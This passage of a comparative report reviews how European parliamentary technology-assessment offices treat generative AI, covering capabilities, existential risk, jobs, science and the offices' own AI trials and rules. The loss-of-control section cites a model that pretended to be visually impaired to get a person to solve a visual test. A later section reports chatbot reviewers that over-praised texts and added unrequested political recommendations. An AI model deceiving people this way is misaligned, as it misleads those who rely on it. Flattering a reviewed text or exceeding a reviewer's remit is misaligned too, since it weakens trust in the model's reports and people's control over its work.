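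Timing explains some of this disagreement. The Rathenau Instituut wrote while the EU was still negotiating the act, and its English edition is inconsistent as a result. One footnote gives the outcome of the talks in December 2023 but still includes a warning about what may happen if the parties fail to agree that month. Teknologirådet published half a year later, when the act's contents were clear. But the Dutch doubts about enforcement do not depend on the act's final wording, and they still apply. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

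### How the claims about AI's abilities have aged

Catalonia's chapter in the 2023 joint report described language models as having "very shallow reasoning capabilities". There was good evidence for this at the time. Albrecht described tests in which ChatGPT got calculations with large numbers wrong, and in one example it answered that ten kilograms of iron weigh more than ten kilograms of feathers. He noted that OpenAI had quickly tried to improve the system's mathematics, but he had been unable to check whether it had succeeded.

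On 2 April 2026 OPECST held a public hearing to update its 2024 report. The record of that hearing, *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), contains a very different description of generative AI. Patrick Pérez, who runs the research laboratory Kyutai, said that chatbots had advanced within a year from primary school level to university level in some fields. He said this was because models now take time over a difficult question and break it into simpler parts, and because they can use outside tools such as calculators, other programs or other AI systems. He also said that models had taken part in the Mathematical Olympiads and could assist with advanced research, and that agents that write code had transformed software development.

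The Rathenau Instituut's 2023 scan warned of "model collapse", in which models become worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. Pérez called this account incomplete. Developers can also produce synthetic data of controlled quality, he said, and use a large, slow model to train a smaller, faster one. He thought this partly explained the past year's progress.

OPECST's members did not fully accept that the models reason. When they met to adopt conclusions on 30 April, Alexandre Sabatou, one of the two rapporteurs, called "reasoning model" a misleading name for what was only an "illusion" of mathematical reasoning. He then described the results as much more robust and praised the models' scores on unfamiliar problems (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 223*, 2026).

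Later results count against his first remark. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that in December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and that the main result has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. People may still dispute whether to call the process reasoning, but a checked proof is correct either way, and the results matter more than the label to a parliament deciding on education or research.

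The warnings about invented facts have held up better, though the risk now depends heavily on the model. Albrecht cited a critic who thought that more time and effort could not solve the problem, and that only new approaches might. Some of the best models still guess often. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the test questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

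Readers can still use the older studies. A test result that gives a date and names the model remains a true record of that model, but claims about what language models can never do, such as the argument Albrecht cited that they cannot form abstractions, need much more caution.

### What OPECST changed in 2026

Corinne Narassiguin, the other rapporteur, said on 30 April that parts of the 2024 report were already obsolete. OPECST adopted seven new recommendations:

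- support research by public and private bodies, and bring start-ups together with companies that could use their products;
- keep basic research in AI diverse, because nobody can predict the next breakthrough;
- encourage "frugal" AI, which needs fewer parameters, less computing power and less energy;
- measure AI's effect on the climate better, and favour uses that help the energy transition;
- train employees, pupils and students;
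- involve companies in stopping "shadow AI", which employees use without telling their employer;
- enforce French and European rules strictly.

The vote was unanimous, but approval was not automatic, since a note on a pesticide had just failed on a six-six tie at the same meeting.

Frugal AI is the most distinctive of these ideas. Sabatou argued that a specialised model can do a particular task as well as a large general one, and that robots and telephones need small models anyway. He insisted that France should not see this as second best. But he also said the large general models seem to be in the lead, and that performance is hard to separate from size and computing power. Frugality therefore looks like a sensible plan for a country with less money than the United States or China, but it is unproven as a way to catch up with them.

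Other members saw a contradiction in French policy. Arnaud Saint-Martin described a data centre planned in his constituency, which a fund from Abu Dhabi is helping to finance and which would consume as much energy as the Flamanville nuclear plant produces. He doubted that such a project would make France more independent. Maxime Laisney thought the recommendations left out the political question of who decides which technologies society should allow to develop.

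### Loss of control and threats to human survival

The offices say relatively little about the most extreme risks, and none estimates their probability. Albrecht gave the subject no section of its own. In a passage on public debate, he wrote only that several groups had asked for more reflection, apparently with very different intentions. In a footnote, he cited the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, along with two criticisms of it. POST reported only, in a companion briefing, that experts hold "varying views" about whether more advanced kinds of AI are possible and when they might arrive.

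The Rathenau Instituut explained the concern more fully. Some experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs so many tasks so well that it becomes highly autonomous. Such a system might begin large-scale operations to pursue goals its developers and users never intended. The institute cited, as a worrying sign, a model that pretended to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a visual test for it. It said this helps explain why some fear that the long-term risk is "incalculable, namely existential". Other experts said that AGI is speculative and distracts from present harms. The institute did not take a side, but it proposed research into how models work and a power to withdraw harmful applications. Both could help, but withdrawing a product is a weak remedy if the system is already beyond its operators' control.

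Teknologirådet described the technology as "becoming harder to understand and control". Its study made the most concrete security proposal of the five. It recommended that Norway strengthen its national capacity to analyse threats and develop risk scenarios, and form its own positions on global AI governance. A government can take these steps without first deciding whether human extinction is likely.

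OPECST gave the subject the most space, about 11 pages, under a heading that mentions "scénarios à la Terminator". Sabatou and colleagues argue that AGI is possible but uncertain, so the existential risk is even less probable. This follows if only AGI could create such a risk, because an outcome that depends on AGI cannot be more likely than AGI itself. But the argument doesn't show that the probability is small, and even a small probability of extinction could justify precautions. Sabatou and colleagues sort opinion into three camps: "techno-pessimists" who see an existential risk and discuss a moratorium, moderate pessimists who want preventive measures, and "techno-optimists" who see no threat and favour light regulation.

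How seriously to take these scenarios depends partly on how fast AI progresses, and OPECST's witnesses had disagreed about that. Sabatou recalled at the April hearing that Yann Le Cun, then at Meta, had predicted much smaller advances, with researchers eventually reaching a hard limit. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had thought that AGI could arrive very soon. Progress since 2024 has gone against Le Cun's prediction, but it is still unclear when AGI will arrive.

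At the same hearing, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, France's national institute for computer science, told OPECST that AI agents raise many questions about cybersecurity, regulation and loss of control. Raja Chatila, a member of OPECST's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible. None of the seven recommendations directly addresses loss of control. In the discussion before the vote, however, Saint-Martin raised the spread of autonomous weapons, and Narassiguin suggested that OPECST might study them. She said that the AI company Anthropic had stopped working with the US defence department over unethical uses of its tools, and warned against relying on companies' own ethics in such important matters.

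## What do the offices say about AI and work, including their own?

After the general studies of generative AI, two of the offices looked at employment separately. POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, a POSTnote by Money-Kyrle and Harris (2025), covers how British workplaces use AI and how this affects job opportunities and working conditions. ITA and ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, wrote the six-page note *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) for the Austrian parliament. The note concentrates on the risks that workers will lose skills and that young people will find it harder to start a career.

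### Jobs, beginners and lost skills

Part of the British evidence came from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation. It surveyed 5,000 UK workers and found that AI made work more intense. Using a regional index, it also found that places with greater "readiness" for AI gained more jobs when employers automated. Such places may well have stronger economies anyway, so the index alone can't show that readiness created the jobs. IFOW also reviewed the POSTnote, which relied on IFOW's own research, before publication.

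An earlier POST article reported on jobs that employers struggle to fill. In a 2022 survey of logistics organisations, 80 per cent of respondents were short of warehouse staff and 60 per cent of drivers. The professional body behind the survey thought that automation, AI and robotics could help. In occupations like these, machines may fill vacancies that people don't want.

ITA and ITAS are more pessimistic, although they call the evidence on employment contradictory. Large IT companies have announced notable job cuts, but they had hired heavily for years and the economy is weak, so AI may not be the main reason. Their note cites a 2025 study by Challapally and colleagues, which found no measurable return on generative AI in about 95 per cent of the organisations examined. Some companies had to rehire staff.

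The two institutes also explain why forecasts are unreliable. Many studies estimate how much of a job a machine could technically do, using standard job descriptions that leave out informal tasks and experience. They tend to underestimate how hard it is to introduce a system in a real workplace. Economic models also rely on assumptions about investment, growth and the speed of adoption. Independent researchers have little access to models still in development, and the IT companies with access have a commercial interest in the debate.

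ITA and ITAS see three recurring patterns. AI affects knowledge-intensive work, including IT, finance and law, more than earlier automation did. Women are more likely than men to hold exposed jobs, for example in administration. Beginners are exposed because entry-level jobs mostly require simpler thinking and book knowledge, which AI can replace more easily than experience.

ITA and ITAS based their point about beginners on a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In a later paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the same researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In November 2026, however, when the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked about entry-level jobs, Andrew Western replied for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that there was "little evidence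 that employers are replacing workers with AI today", according to UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). Both statements could be true, because an employer can hire fewer beginners without replacing existing staff.

ITA and ITAS expect job losses in the near future. They reason that studies predicting new jobs will offset the losses assume AI will greatly speed up economic growth, and that no such growth is visible. This is a good objection to those studies but a weak basis for predicting job losses. If most companies gain little from AI, as the 95 per cent figure suggests, they also have less reason to cut jobs because of it.

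The note is more convincing on people who keep their jobs. When AI takes over routine tasks, the remaining work is harder, and someone also has to supervise and correct the system. This fits IFOW's survey result. Supervision requires judgement and experience, which beginners may never gain if employers cut the posts in which people used to learn, or if AI does the exercises for them. Experienced staff can also lose skills, and ITA and ITAS cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. If their workload also grows, experienced staff may no longer be able to check the AI's proposals properly, even though they are supposed to make the final decision.

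POST, as usual, leaves policy to members of parliament. ITA and ITAS see a considerable need for political action. They discuss training first but doubt it would be enough if jobs became scarce. Other measures under discussion include strengthening care work, stimulating the economy and expanding the welfare state. They point out that OpenAI itself has discussed higher levies on capital, a public wealth fund and shorter working hours on full pay. Their note gives no costs or expected effects for any of these ideas, and they propose a full study of how to combine them.

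They also favour an observatory to monitor AI in the Austrian labour market, for which the labour ministry had commissioned a roadmap in 2024. Britain has already set up a similar body. Western's answer mentions an AI Economics Institute, which received £23 million in the 2026 budget.

### Dutch plans for AI in science

Scientists are among the knowledge workers AI affects, and the Rathenau Instituut has a separate project on them, *AI and Science*. EPTA's database lists it as running from June 2025 to October 2026. The researchers want to know how AI changes scientific knowledge, what quality control it requires and which skills scientists will need.

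They use "backcasting", a method that starts with a desirable future and works backwards to the decisions needed to reach it. Rathenau Instituut's *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst* (2026) records a meeting on 31 March at which about 25 experts discussed three visions of Dutch science in 2040:

- In "accelerating" science, researchers direct a team of AI models. Funders pay for data, infrastructure and models instead of people and projects.
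- In "shared" science, AI helps citizens become equal partners in research. Universities train both groups to use it and reward scientists for working with the public.
- In "craft" science, researchers use AI cautiously and work more slowly. Strict codes govern its use, and each researcher may publish only a limited number of papers.

Some participants wanted to combine the three visions. Others objected that the visions justify different spending, since money for better models and data can't also pay for more staff. Most rejected a complete ban on generative AI because they thought it would isolate Dutch science. A few experts believed that the technology had already reached its limit, but the mathematical results of the following months contradict this. The exercise helps show which choices belong together, but it can't show which future is likely.

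The institute promised a report on the policies and political choices behind each vision. It does not seem to have come out by early December 2026.

The institute has asked for rules ahead of that report. Rathenau Instituut's *Wetenschapsbeleid onder druk* (2026) lists reaching agreements on generative AI in research as one of five challenges for science policy in the coming government's term. In May one of the institute's researchers published an opinion piece, *Universities must act now to regulate AI-use in science* (2026). Dutch universities advise against tools like ChatGPT but let staff decide. The researcher doubted that this was fair to young scientists, for whom one more publication can determine whether they get a permanent job or a temporary one. The researcher also wrote that parliament should settle the conflicts between values such as efficiency and sustainability, and that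 different disciplines may then need their own rules.

The Dutch academy of sciences was already revising its code of conduct, and the new version was due to take effect in autumn 2026. Bergshoeff's *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science* quotes a draft that tells scientists to use only technologies "whose functionality is known and scientifically validated". A strict reading of this would rule out most chatbots. Yet about 58 per cent of scientists already use some form of AI, according to a survey by the publisher Elsevier that Bergshoeff cites.

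### Trying the tools in their own work

The offices face the same decision, because their staff also search literature, interview experts and write reports. In May 2024 the Norwegian Board of Technology held a workshop in Svalbard on the subject for the directors of EPTA's members. A second workshop followed in Copenhagen that October. In spring 2025 the board began systematic tests with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to its project page.

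By autumn 2025, staff at the Norwegian Board of Technology had applied AI to 35 tasks. The board's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (2026) lists among them finding experts and interested groups, horizon scanning, developing scenarios and running virtual expert groups. The last is close to the board's own speciality, the expert group. Project managers judged each use by its effect on reliability, relevance, legitimacy and time.

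The Norwegian Board of Technology found AI tools useful for testing ideas early in a project and for well-defined jobs such as summaries, translations and meeting notes. But the tools had less effect on productivity, relevance and overall quality than the board had expected. It calls these findings preliminary because the tools change so quickly.

*Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAB set up a working group on AI in spring 2024 and hired a data scientist in February 2025. A 2026 article of the same title, by Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, describes two pilot projects.

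The first was part of TAB's horizon scanning. Staff collected more than 1.2 million posts from social media and newspapers about infrastructure and sorted them into themes using topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share. Generative AI then summarised the themes. The results helped staff check their manual findings and notice gaps. However, the sources were unbalanced and some results were false, so checking took a long time.

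For the second pilot, TAB created three chatbot reviewers, which played a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a varied group of citizens. In October 2025 staff from EPTA's member offices met in Bern and tried them on an EPTA report. The chatbots were good at finding repetition, awkward wording and claims based more on hype than on events. They also missed things, praised the text too much and sometimes added unrequested political recommendations, which is a serious fault in a reviewer for an office that leaves decisions to politicians. Some staff thought the chatbots took more time than they saved, while others valued the extra comments.

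Mehler and colleagues conclude that AI saves time on small, repetitive tasks such as translation and on some intermediate steps in larger studies. For more complex uses, it has not saved much time overall, because people have to check the results. ITAS researchers interviewed four TAB employees, who noticed that work had sped up somewhat. They also noticed that AI leads people to produce more text, which others then need AI to read.

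POST reports the clearest gain from using AI in its own work. For its 2024 horizon scan, it consulted hundreds of experts on issues parliament may face over the next five years, and worked with an Open University academic to process the replies with an AI tool. Bennett writes that this allowed a larger and more inclusive consultation than POST could otherwise have run, but he doesn't say how often the tool misread or overlooked a reply. POST is also trying AI on interview notes and on summaries of its longer briefings.

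All this is weak evidence about what AI can do for an office. The Norwegian results are the impressions of the project managers themselves, who could only guess how long a task would have taken without AI. TAB describes two pilots and four interviews, and POST describes one consultation. None of the three offices reports a control group. The models are also out of date. TAB's guidelines of November 2025 still cite GPT-5 as an example, while OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6.2 Astra. A repeat of the Norwegian trial with a newer model could easily turn out better, at least for tasks that the earlier model couldn't do well. But a better model would reduce the time people spend checking its output only if the office could safely check less.

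### Rules for using AI in technology assessment

Staff from ITAS, ITA and TAB had identified what was at stake before most of these trials began. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) starts from three conditions for good advice to parliaments. The advice must be credible, meaning it meets scientific standards and treats different views fairly. It must be relevant and timely. It must also be legitimate, which depends on independence from parties and interest groups and on open cooperation with parliament. The Norwegian criteria are nearly the same.

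Some of the problems they describe affect technology assessment more than other research. The offices often study subjects too new to appear much in a model's training data. They also combine very different kinds of documents, which AI tools summarise less well than similar scientific papers. The same question can produce different answers, so nobody can repeat the analysis exactly. Jahnel and colleagues also cite research in which language models imitating groups of people gave more uniform opinions than the real groups. This is a good reason to be wary of TAB's simulated citizens and Norway's virtual experts, since offices consult people partly to hear disagreement.

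Jahnel and colleagues add that even with more accurate models, the offices would still have to consider energy and water use, the low pay of workers who label training data, doubts about copyright, and Europe's dependence on foreign companies. The researchers also fear that technology assessors could lose skills by relying on AI, a danger ITA later described for other professions. Their claim that language models can't be expected to solve logical problems is out of date, but these concerns don't depend on it.

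In November 2025 TAB (2025) turned such concerns into guidelines for its staff and for the outside experts it commissions. The main rules are:

- Only people can be authors, and they bear full responsibility for any AI output they use.
- AI must not be the only source for anything TAB publishes.
- Authors must check AI output against other sources and disclose which tools they used and for what. Spelling and grammar checks are exempt.
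- Staff may enter confidential material, such as unpublished expert reports, only into tools that comply with EU data protection law, don't store it for long and don't use it for training.
- Staff need the rights holder's permission before they enter copyrighted material.
- AI must not decide how good a report or a bid for a contract is.

The copyright rule may be the hardest to follow. Most scientific articles are copyrighted, so a researcher who wants a chatbot to compare 50 of them might need permission from many publishers. The disclosure rule is easier, although TAB leaves its exact form to the authors. POST's staff also work under parliamentary rules on AI and data.

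For now, TAB has ruled out tools that log in to a user's password-protected services and act on the user's behalf. It will reconsider once ways for people to supervise such systems are more mature. One of its next studies for the Bundestag will examine the potential and risks of AI agents. The study is part of a work programme of three full projects and nine compact studies, which the research committee approved on 24 June 2026 and which runs until the end of 2027. According to TAB, the first projects were due to start later in 2026.
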